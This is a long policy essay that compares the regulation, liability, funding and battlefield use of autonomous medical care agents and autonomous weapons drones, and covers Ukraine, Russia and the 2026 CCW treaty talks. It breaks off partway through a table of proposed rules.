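They also argue that armies will use the machines for speed. They cite an account of Maven in which an operator could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Since a person approved those targets, this is evidence about rushed approval more than about autonomous weapons. But it suggests that armies may use the time they save for more strikes instead of better checks, as the US seems to have done on the first day in Iran. Shabibi reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the US introduced AI into its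 targeting there, though other changes in the campaign could have contributed. The Brennan Center notes that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested.

Heller is mostly describing what machines could do, while Schwarz and Renic are describing what armies are likely to do with them, so both could be right. But part of the disagreement is moral, and no test of the machines could settle it. Heller points out that soldiers already fire at places where they think the enemy may be, without knowing whom they will hit. Schwarz and Renic answer that such a soldier at least understands what it means to kill someone, and they would object to autonomous weapons even if these killed fewer civilians. Heller thinks this gets the priorities wrong.

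Tests could settle some of the remaining questions. Researchers could film actors surrendering, pretending to surrender and fighting, in bad light and from many angles, and compare how well software and soldiers under pressure tell them apart. The software might well do better, but that would only show that it was better at the part of distinction that a camera can capture. To show that a machine was better at proportionality, people would first have to agree on the right answers.

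Killing is easier than killing lawfully. The lawful task can be only slightly harder when the targets are submarines or incoming missiles, because people have done most of the legal work before they switch on the weapon. They can't do that work in advance for the man near the clinic, because whether killing him is lawful depends on what he does in the next few seconds, who is inside the clinic and what his death would achieve.

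## How much of the difference comes from rules, consent and money?

Suppose an American company has built both a care agent and an armed drone and wants to get them into use. To sell the care agent, it has to convince an outside regulator that the agent is safe and works, but an army that wants the drone mostly has to convince its own officials. So some of the lead that weapons seem to have over health care could come from the rules, or from who pays and who suffers when something goes wrong, rather than from the tasks themselves.

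### The care agent's route to patients

The company first has to find out whether the law treats its software as a medical device. *Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (McNair and Price, 2022) describes an exemption that Congress created in 2016 for software that gives recommendations to health professionals. It applies only if the professional can check the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA relaxed its reading of this exemption in January 2026, but an agent that changes a patient's doses by itself still wouldn't qualify.

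The FDA sorts devices into three classes by the danger to patients if they fail. Class III devices sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and they need premarket approval, the most demanding review. The FDA could put the care agent in Class III, because a wrong dose of a heart drug can kill. It could also put the agent in Class II, as it did with the software in some automated insulin pumps, and the agent would then have to meet special controls instead.

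Next, the company would need evidence from a trial, which requires permission from the FDA and an ethics board, and informed consent from every patient. No rule fixes the number of patients or the length of the trial. McNair and Price point out that the FDA has long been flexible about evidence, even for Class III devices, and generally asks for less clinical evidence for devices than for drugs because devices tend to fail in more predictable ways. They doubt that AI fails as predictably, since its designers may go on learning from its mistakes after release.

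Once the agent is on sale, the company must report any death or serious injury the agent may have contributed to, normally within 30 days, to the FDA. It also needs a new review for any significant change to the software, unless the FDA has already agreed to a plan for such changes.

### The drone's route to the front

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The government's own lawyers make this judgment, and they might approve a drone for attacking tanks in an empty desert but not for use in villages. The article doesn't require any particular tests, outside inspection or publication of the result, and only a minority of the states it binds are known to carry out such reviews. The United States isn't bound by the article, but Pentagon policy requires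 a legal review of every new weapon.

The drone also has to satisfy Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before soldiers get it. Tests have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. If the company later makes a big enough change to the algorithms, the targets or the setting, the drone needs both approvals again.

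The directive sets out a process that is serious on paper, but it gives no figures for the "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It makes one official responsible for establishing them, so a drone that hits the wrong vehicle one time in 20 might pass or fail depending on who makes the decision.

As with the care agent, a lot depends on classification. A semi-autonomous weapon, which can attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, doesn't need the senior approvals. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, the directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. A company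 could therefore have good reason to say its drone attacks "that formation" rather than "any tank in the area".

The directive also leaves out mines, cyber weapons and any software that isn't itself a weapon system, which presumably includes Maven. Medical law similarly exempts software that only advises, provided the doctor can check the reasons for its advice. The directive sets no such condition for software that recommends targets.

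These rules may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published the update, if it has finished it. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so the new text could tighten or loosen the rules.

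### Who sees the results

| | Care agent | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | FDA reviewers see them, and the public gets a summary | Pentagon officials see them, and may classify them |
| Approval | The FDA lists it publicly | The Pentagon need not announce it |
| A serious failure | The company must report it, and the FDA publishes most reports | The armed forces investigate, and decide what to release |
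| Stopping its use | The company, the FDA, a hospital, a doctor or the patient | Commanders and Pentagon leaders |

The military column reflects actual practice, not just a worst case. After the 2023 directive took effect, reporters from DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking the Pentagon whether any autonomous weapons had been through the new review, and it didn't say. The unpublished report on the Minab school strike is a more recent example of secrecy. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and few waivers, and noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has flown its own armed drones.

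Congress sees a little more than the public does. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior approvals, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the Pentagon must now report each waiver to the defence committees, with the reason and its expected duration.

The difference between medical and military suppliers in their power to stop a product is likely to grow. A medical company that finds a fault can recall its device. The presidential memorandum calls for contracts that prevent any company from disabling or materially changing an AI system that the armed forces rely on, unless the government knows and approves. That makes sense for an army that doesn't want a supplier to switch off its weapons during a war, but it also means that an engineer who discovers a dangerous bug can't fix it until an official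 agrees.

### Europe's AI law covers only one of them

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It could still cover a military drone's vision software if the company that made it also sold it for finding lost hikers. The stated reasons for the exemption are that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is a better framework for weapons.

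The care agent would almost certainly fall in the Act's high-risk class. An AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, and EU device law requires that assessment for most software that helps diagnose or treat people. The agent's maker would have to manage risks throughout the product's life, keep logs, check the training data and make sure people can oversee the agent.

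So far, this difference exists mostly on paper. The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices were due to begin in August 2027, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties wouldn't apply directly. The older law on medical devices is what holds back care agents in Europe, and it would apply even without the AI Act.

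### Who pays for a mistake?

The woman with diabetes and heart failure can turn the care agent down. If she accepts it and it harms her, she can complain to the hospital or the regulator, switch to another doctor, or sue. A farmer whom the drone mistakes for a soldier never agreed to its use. If he survives, he will find it almost impossible to sue in an American court, because the law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes combat and harm abroad. Congress allows the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on payments to civilians it has harmed, but the Pentagon doesn't have to pay anyone.

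This affects how many errors an organisation will put up with. Suppose that each use of a machine brings its owner a benefit *b*, that each error does harm *h*, and that the owner bears a share *s* of that harm. If *p* is the chance of an error, the machine is worth using, from the owner's point of view, as long as:

p < b ÷ (s × h)

Suppose each use of a machine is worth $100 to its owner and each error does $1 million of harm (both figures are invented for illustration). An owner who pays for all the harm would want fewer than one error in 10,000 uses. An owner who pays for only 5% of it would accept one in 500, which is 20 times as many, even though the machine, the task and the victims are the same.

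Medicine does not compensate injured people generously either. Localio and colleagues matched New York hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's toughest device review, protects a device's maker from many claims under state law. Patients can therefore have less power to sue over these devices than over ones that passed an easier review. Arms makers have similar protection if they built what the government specified and warned it of dangers they knew about.

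Lawsuits alone can't explain why hospitals are so much more careful than armies. Patients' freedom to walk away, regulators, and the threat of doctors losing their licences probably matter more. Consent can also make people more willing to accept errors, because they get the benefit as well as the risk. People with defibrillators accept some unnecessary shocks, and a patient with no cardiologist nearby might knowingly accept a mediocre care agent.

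Armies do bear some of the consequences of their own errors. In a letter about the rewrite of the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He also warned that the United States could lose bases or overflight rights after an incident, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Those losses could be very large, but they depend on who the victims are, because an ally can close an airbase and a farmer in a country already at war with the United States has no similar way to respond.

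### Where the money goes

The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, the first budget to list them separately. For 2027 it asked for about $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but nearly all of that depended on Congress passing a separate spending bill. No public spending on medical AI is close to these amounts. ADVOCATE, the federal heart failure project, gets about $16 million a year.

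But these figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the military money buys aircraft and boats. The 2026 request included about $1.2 billion, or 9%, for software and for making the systems work together. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with money in AI companies, estimated that American health care organisations spent a similar amount, $1.4 billion, on AI tools in 2025. If software took the same share of the 2027 request, it would come to about $4.9 billion, well above the health care figure.

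Private investment points the other way. Rock Health, which tracks the industry, counted $14.2 billion of investment in American digital health start-ups in 2025, and 54% of it went to companies that use AI:

0.54 × 14.2 = 7.7

The $7.7 billion that AI health start-ups raised in 2025 is more than six times what the Pentagon requested for autonomy software in 2026, which casts doubt on the simple claim that weapons get more money. But private investors also back weapons. Anduril alone raised $2.5 billion in June 2025, about a third of the health start-ups' total for the year.

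Much of the health money also goes to jobs other than looking after people. Menlo estimates that about $600 million of the $1.4 billion went on software that writes up doctors' notes and $450 million on medical coding and billing. Hospitals buy these tools because they save staff time straight away. If a care agent prevents a heart attack in 2031, the savings go to whoever insures the patient then, which may not be the insurer that paid for the agent. An army doesn't have this problem because it both buys the drone and wants the vehicle destroyed.

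Getting paid can also take time after a product is approved. Autonomous retinal screening had no American billing code of its own until 2021, about three years after the FDA authorised it.

### Loose medical rules and strict military ones

The medical rules are looser than they look, because most AI devices reach the market once the FDA agrees that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new trial. Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined 903 AI devices in JAMA Network Open in 2025. Public documents reported a clinical study for only 56% of them and stated that there hadn't been one for 24%. Only 12 devices (about 1.3%) had a randomised trial.

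That is thin evidence, but most of these devices help doctors read scans, and it is often reasonable to test such a tool on stored scans. The retinal screening system works without a doctor, and it had to go through a proper trial. The care agent would presumably face at least that. The rules are strictest for software marketed as medical. People often ask general-purpose chatbots about their symptoms, though no regulator approved the chatbots for that use.

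Military rules can also be strict. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 text came out, calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". Just Security found no reports that the US military had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Here the rules, or the customs around them, limit the use of a weapon that already works technically. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes the Pentagon's approvals even for weapons that shoot down drones as "historically lengthy". The November memo she covers is meant to speed them up.

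But the Pentagon writes these rules, applies them and can waive them. The congressional watchdog reported in October that Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that oversees realistic testing of weapons would lose two-thirds of its budget under the 2027 request, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive does bind the Pentagon's staff, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues go too far when they write that no binding standards govern how military AI is designed, validated or deployed. But nobody outside the Pentagon can enforce the directive. Nguyen and Horowitz, in an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, note that the presidential memorandum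 also leaves accountability to the chain of command rather than to external regulators.

A Senate committee voted in June to turn the review process into law. Its draft would require weapons to record how they selected their targets, and would set up a repository for failures and near misses. That would bring the drone's rules somewhat closer to the care agent's, although the repository would belong to the Pentagon. Congress hadn't passed the final bill by early December.

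### If the two products swapped rules

Under medical rules, autonomous weapons would be rarer and arrive later. The drone's maker would have to run a trial measuring how often the drone hit the wrong people, get an outside regulator to accept the result, and report every suspected civilian death within 30 days. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could probably pass, but the drone that searches a marked area probably couldn't, because nobody can inspect most of the places it would strike.

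Under military rules, a few senior officials could approve the care agent after private tests, and it might reach patients two or three years sooner. But the company would still have to wait for long-term results, and the agent would be no better at finding out about symptoms the woman forgot to mention, because the FDA didn't create either problem.

Many poorer countries have weak rules on medical software, so if regulation were the main obstacle, agents that manage chronic illness on their own should have appeared there first. They don't seem to have. Penda's clinics in Nairobi, for example, use a language model only to assist their staff. But those countries also have less money to pay for such agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. Military AI guidance didn't become common quickly either, despite a desperate war and a tolerance for misses. Very few of the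 drones Ukraine built in 2024 had it.

Rules, consent and money probably explain most of the gap for narrow medical jobs, such as adjusting the drugs for one illness, where machines may already be good enough to help patients who have no specialist. They probably explain less than half of the gap for the whole job of looking after the woman for years. They explain more on the military side, since the drone looks ready largely because nobody has to count the people it hits by mistake.

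## What does this mean for which weapons are built and who gets them?

If armies rarely have to count the people they hit by mistake, they can field autonomous weapons long before those weapons can identify whom they may lawfully kill. Armies would then probably use them first against targets that software recognises easily and that have few civilians nearby, such as missiles, radars, ships and military vehicles, and later against people. They would probably also prefer many cheap weapons to a few reliable ones, because they can make up for misses by sending more.

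### From missiles to people

The older weapons fit the predicted order. Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that since at least the 1980s, countries have had defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The Harpy, which dives on radars, appeared in the 1990s. Drones that search for their own targets on land came much later. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first Shahed attack drone with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. That October, Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk intercepted a V2U, a Russian drone that identifies and selects targets by itself.

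Ease of recognition may not fully explain this order. Warships got automatic defences early partly because missiles arrive too fast for a crew to respond. Landmines don't fit the order, since they killed people long before anyone built a Harpy. People come last only if the weapon has to tell one person from another. Landmines don't have to do that, and neither did the ten drones reportedly sent to attack everything near Bakhmut.

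Russia's choice of targets in Zaporizhzhia fits only half of the prediction. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Russia aimed its test drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres. It isn't clear why. Propane tanks are good targets for software because they are large, don't move and look much alike. But they stand where civilians buy fuel, so Russia doesn't seem to be limiting the drones to places without civilians. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), says V2U drones have attacked groups of people, including at markets, but this is weak evidence because an AI system wrote the summary from news coverage.

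Even military vehicles are harder to detect than the prediction implies. A Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see, including tanks. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says in The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) that one of its programs detects about 70% of enemy hardware, in about 2.2 seconds. It therefore misses about 30%, which is consistent with the officer's account. The enemy can also make its equipment harder to recognise. After Ukrainian drones struck Russian air bases in 2025, Russia repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them so that they no longer matched the images in a drone's memory.

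### Cheap drones and less cheap ones

There is strong evidence that countries are building cheap weapons in large numbers. In April 2025 Vladimir Putin said that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Ukraine built nearly two million in 2024.

Guidance software has made the choice between cheap and reliable less stark. The Strategist reports that the simplest guidance module from one Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs $150. Suppose a piloted drone costs $500 and succeeds 15% of the time, and that the module raises this to 75%, in the middle of the range that CSIS reported. The cost of each success would be:

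Without the module: 500 ÷ 0.15 = $3,333

With the module: 650 ÷ 0.75 = $867

The module would pay for itself even if it raised the success rate only to 20%, which is a good reason to expect these modules to spread. However, developers told Euromaidan Press that good cameras, especially thermal ones, are expensive, and that costly electronics make little sense in a machine built to be destroyed.

Russia's long-range drones are a partial counterexample. According to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week in May 2026, and Ukraine shot them down at a high rate with small interceptor drones. Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered models, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July.

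Large numbers of cheap weapons beat a few good ones only until the defence becomes cheap as well. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 77% of the jet drones and 91% of the others in a week in late November. By the news site's count, Ukraine failed to stop 255 jets and roughly 70 others, which implies that Russia launched about 1,100 jets and 780 others. A jet was about two and a half times as likely to get through (23% against 9%), so on this measure it was the better buy if it cost less than two and a half times as much.

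### Russell's weapons of mass destruction

An army can't attack with more piloted drones at once than it has pilots. Autonomy removes that limit. Stuart Russell objects to autonomous weapons mainly for this reason, rather than because they make mistakes. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that one person or a small group could launch as many as they could afford, perhaps tens of thousands or even millions. The result could be as deadly as a hydrogen bomb, but the weapons would spread like small arms such as the AK-47, about 100 million of which are in non-government hands.

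He thinks they would be worse than nuclear weapons in some ways. In Issues in Science and Technology, he writes that an attacker could select victims by age, sex or ethnicity and would leave the city standing. A war could also grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without anyone crossing an obvious threshold.

Russell imagined that each weapon might cost as little as a landmine, about £6, so a million would cost £6 million. Ukrainian prices aren't that low yet. A million of the $150 modules would cost $150 million, not including the aircraft. That is probably too much for most terrorist groups, but many governments could afford it, since it is roughly the price of two modern fighter jets.

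Russell's case applies to small weapons aimed at people, and he says the arguments about submarines and fighter aircraft are different. He conceded to the Lords that a group like Islamic State, which had already converted civilian drones into weapons, would gain "no particular advantage" from autonomy with so few drones. Ten drones need only ten pilots, and he expected human pilots to be more effective for the foreseeable future. He worries instead about mass production, which he thinks such a group could not manage in secret.

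Events mostly support Russell's concession. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles halved Saudi Arabia's oil output, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. Yemen's Houthi rebels claimed the attack, though the United States blamed Iran, and the drones probably weren't fully autonomous. But Russell was speaking in 2023, when guidance modules were more expensive and freelancers couldn't yet use a coding agent to work on a drone swarm. A small group without skilled pilots now has more to gain from autonomy than he acknowledged, even if it still can't build a million drones.

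### The sole ownership fallacy

Russell calls it the "sole ownership fallacy" to assume that only one's own armed forces, and perhaps their allies, will have autonomous weapons. He hears it whenever someone says these weapons keep "our soldiers" out of harm's way, which is true only if the other side has none. He compares autonomous weapons to biological weapons. In the 1960s, American scientists warned President Johnson that if the US biological weapons programme succeeded, it would create cheap weapons of mass destruction that others could use against the United States. President Nixon gave up the programme in 1969.

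Ukraine doesn't seem to have had drones that choose their own targets to itself for long. If the accounts of the Bakhmut test and the V2U are both right, Russia was using them little more than a year after Ukraine tried them. Restrictions on sales didn't prevent this. Nvidia doesn't sell its small computers in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that they are available through resale markets.

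A lead can still be worth having. According to The Strategist, Ukraine retains an edge because it updates its technology quickly and works with Western partners. Scharre argues that in past military revolutions, being first with the technology mattered less than working out how to use it, and rivals can't buy that knowledge from a reseller.

The assumption that only one side will have these weapons does hold in one case, when a government uses them on its own unarmed citizens. Scharre notes that some dictatorships have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on protesters, and that autonomous weapons could take away soldiers' ability to refuse. He doubts that this alone would let a tiny group seize power, but thinks it could help one hold power for longer.

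### Scharre's objections

In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute made *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny autonomous drones massacre politicians and students. Scharre agreed that the technology existed but thought the rest was implausible. He called the film "very much science fiction" in a reply excerpted by CNAS (2017), the think tank where he works. He listed four assumptions behind the film, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), and called them questionable at best.

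| Assumption that Scharre rejected | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction | Russia and Ukraine build millions of drones, but most are larger, have pilots and attack military targets |
| No effective defence exists | Ukraine stops most long-range drones, but small drones cause most casualties at the front |
| Governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists | Consumer electronics reach almost anyone, but there is no clear public case of terrorists using advanced autonomous weapons |
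| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | The attack on Saudi oil used 25 drones and missiles, far short of mass destruction |

The war has weakened Scharre's objection about production the most. No government is known to have built drones for mass killing, so he is right so far about their intentions. But Russia and Ukraine have built the factories anyway, for ordinary war, and a cheap module can already take over part of the pilot's job. Mass production was the hardest step in Russell's scenario to hide, and the two countries have completed most of it openly.

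Scharre wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film. A photograph in Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* shows netting across the front of a nursery in the Russian city of Belgorod to keep out Ukrainian drones. But a net protects one building, not people in the street. And a defence that stops 91% of drones, as Ukraine's did with the slower long-range models, would let through 900 out of 10,000. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, thinks defending cities against small drones is a hard research problem, partly because governments can't spread secret military equipment over cities or put it in police cars.

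Russell and Scharre disagree less about terrorists than the argument over the film suggests. Scharre accepts that nobody can keep crude autonomous drones away from terrorists. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he predicted larger attacks by armed groups, with more autonomy and eventually swarms, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction". Russell accepts that the software will spread and wants to control the physical weapons.

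Scharre and Russell disagree about whether governments will build small antipersonnel weapons in huge numbers and then lose control of them. In a later reply, excerpted in CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that such disagreements are as much about politics and institutions as about engineering. Nine years after the film, nothing like its massacres has happened, and Scharre's forecast has done better than Russell's fears. But his forecast now depends much more on governments' restraint than on the difficulty of making the weapons.

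### Waiting while the enemy doesn't

Competition might push a government that would prefer to wait into using autonomous weapons before they can reliably tell fighters from civilians. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made faster but worse decisions. If keeping a person involved in each decision loses battles, an army has a strong reason to remove that person, even if its officers would rather not.

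Ukrainian officials make a similar argument. Tsvok told AP that Ukraine has to make decisions faster than the enemy and that AI is "about our survival". Ukraine still forbids fully autonomous attacks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. But Meduza reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said its forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, with no known deaths. The tests may technically comply with the rule, but Ukraine is clearly preparing in case it drops the rule.

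Speed is only one reason to automate weapons, and perhaps not the main one. If software spots a parked truck in two seconds, a person can usually spend another ten looking at it, unless jamming has cut the link. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and Russia hunts Ukrainian drone pilots. A drone developer told Euromaidan Press that with autonomy, one operator could attack several targets at once. An army short of pilots would want that even if its machines were no faster than people.

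Competition also gives armies much stronger reasons to avoid some mistakes than others. A drone that misses wastes money, and one that hits its own side's soldiers makes the other soldiers refuse to work near it. Euromaidan Press's sources said that many Ukrainians, and even some Russians, were wary of AI weapons for fear of friendly fire. Armies therefore have military reasons to improve hit rates and to teach drones to recognise their own troops, but competition gives them much less reason to spare civilians. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will push aside human decisions about civilians and proportionate force altogether.

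She thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. Scharre expects machine-speed war along a whole front to take decades, mostly because armies are slow to change how they fight. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because getting thousands of drones to hunt separately is much easier than getting them to work together. The swarm that Firstpost described in 2025 as the first used in combat had three drones. If large swarms do arrive, Scharre worries that two of them could escalate a fight before anyone could intervene. Nobody can suspend a war the way stock exchanges suspend trading when algorithms cause a crash.

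### Drones that hunt drones

Shooting down a drone is also a narrow task, and usually easy to do lawfully. Russell's proposed ban excludes missile defences, which he calls autonomous but not lethal because their targets aren't people. If narrow tasks are the easiest to automate, defenders should benefit as well as attackers.

Harasym and colleagues report that Ukrainian interceptor drones flew nearly 55% more missions in March 2026 than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, says that interceptors account for nearly 30% of aerial kills and succeed up to 95% of the time with AI assistance. The 95% figure probably reflects the best units in favorable conditions. The interceptors also save expensive missiles for targets that only missiles can stop.

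But a city's defenders have a maintenance goal, which is to keep the city from being hit, and a single miss can break it. The jet drones also exposed a common-mode failure, because a drone that can outrun one interceptor can outrun all others of the same type. By October about a third of the jet drones were getting through, according to *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026).

Ukraine responded with faster interceptors that use AI for the final approach, and with variety. Katola describes six ways in which its forces shot down jets within 13 days, including the cannon of an F-16, a ground robot and a laser that is still too new for mass production. By early December Ukraine was shooting down about 80% of them. The commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, still called the other 20% "a bloody awful situation", Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones,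 Drapatyi says*, reports. On the late November figures, a second layer of defence that was equally good and failed independently would have cut the number of jets getting through from 255 to:

255 × 0.23 = 59

Interceptors can also harm people, through falling wreckage or by hitting a crewed aircraft, as Patriot missiles did in 2003. Ukraine's ban on full autonomy covers interceptors too, and even Alexander Kokhanovskyy's new interceptor battery keeps a human check at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. That check is probably less useful here than anywhere else in the war, because few people fly where the jets do and the jets leave little time for it. An army could drop the check for interceptors and keep it for drones that attack people, but much of the guidance technology is the same, and a developer who has made it work in the air will find it easier to adapt it to targets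 on the ground.

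## Which rules would fit the problem?

If an army lets interceptor drones attack on their own but keeps a person in charge of drones that attack people, it needs a clear distinction between the two, which no treaty provides. The general laws of war cover every weapon, but governments have never agreed on rules written for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they put off deciding whether such rules should be binding.

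### What governments agreed in Geneva

The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so each has a veto. Its review conference ended on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules.

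The word "elaborate" was a concession to Russia. Løvold (2026), whose employer, Lex International, wants a treaty, describes how the text changed overnight in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about 2 a.m., the draft still had states negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the draft contained neither. States could still turn the result into a binding protocol, but only if Russia and the United States agree.

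The conference's president, Julien Thöni, was more hopeful. He said the next two years should establish which weapons states can forbid under the laws of war and which they can only regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

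In December 2025, the draft still limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That limit was gone by July 2026, as ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out. In September, on the last day of talks among government experts, American and Russian diplomats had other requirements removed. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) mentions a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), written for China's state news agency, adds a requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way.

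Both articles repeat reporting from The Washington Post, but Austria's delegate made a similar complaint in public, saying that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Tan also notes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains provisions much like the deleted ones. The Americans may therefore object less to the practices than to being obligated to other countries to follow them.

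Most governments want to go further. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to begin negotiations, with nine abstaining. Five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution mentioned only "an instrument", which need not be binding. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), which is a better measure of support for a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year.

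Russia thinks existing law is enough. Its delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose the form that control takes, according to a machine-made transcript of a September meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The United States prefers voluntary guidelines. According to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), the United States speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgement", while France insists on a person in the decision loop.

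China's position is less clear. It was not among the five that voted no, and at the September meeting it supported developing rules within the CCW by consensus, which would preserve its veto. But in a 2022 paper for the CCW, it proposed a ban that would cover hardly any real weapons, because it would apply only to those with several extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started.

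### What Trump and Xi said

While diplomats in Geneva were arguing over verbs, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing an agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi, who had just met in Shenzhen. They agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent further: "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.)

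Requiring a person in every decision is a different rule from requiring one only for "major" actions. The first would bar interceptor drones from firing on their own, while the second would let a drone choose which truck to destroy, because destroying one truck is hardly a major action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

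Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the two leaders' agreement did not appear in any written statement released after their talks. In China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it.

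### Six proposals and three strikes

A rule could address the problem by restricting autonomous weapons to tasks that stay narrow even when they have to be done lawfully. It could also require armies to count their mistakes, or it could limit how many weapons they can launch. The table shows whether each of six proposals would have ruled out each of three attacks.

| Proposed rule | Ten drones told to attack everything near Bakhmut | Drone sent to hit propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia | Missiles that hit the school in Minab |
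|---|---|---|---|
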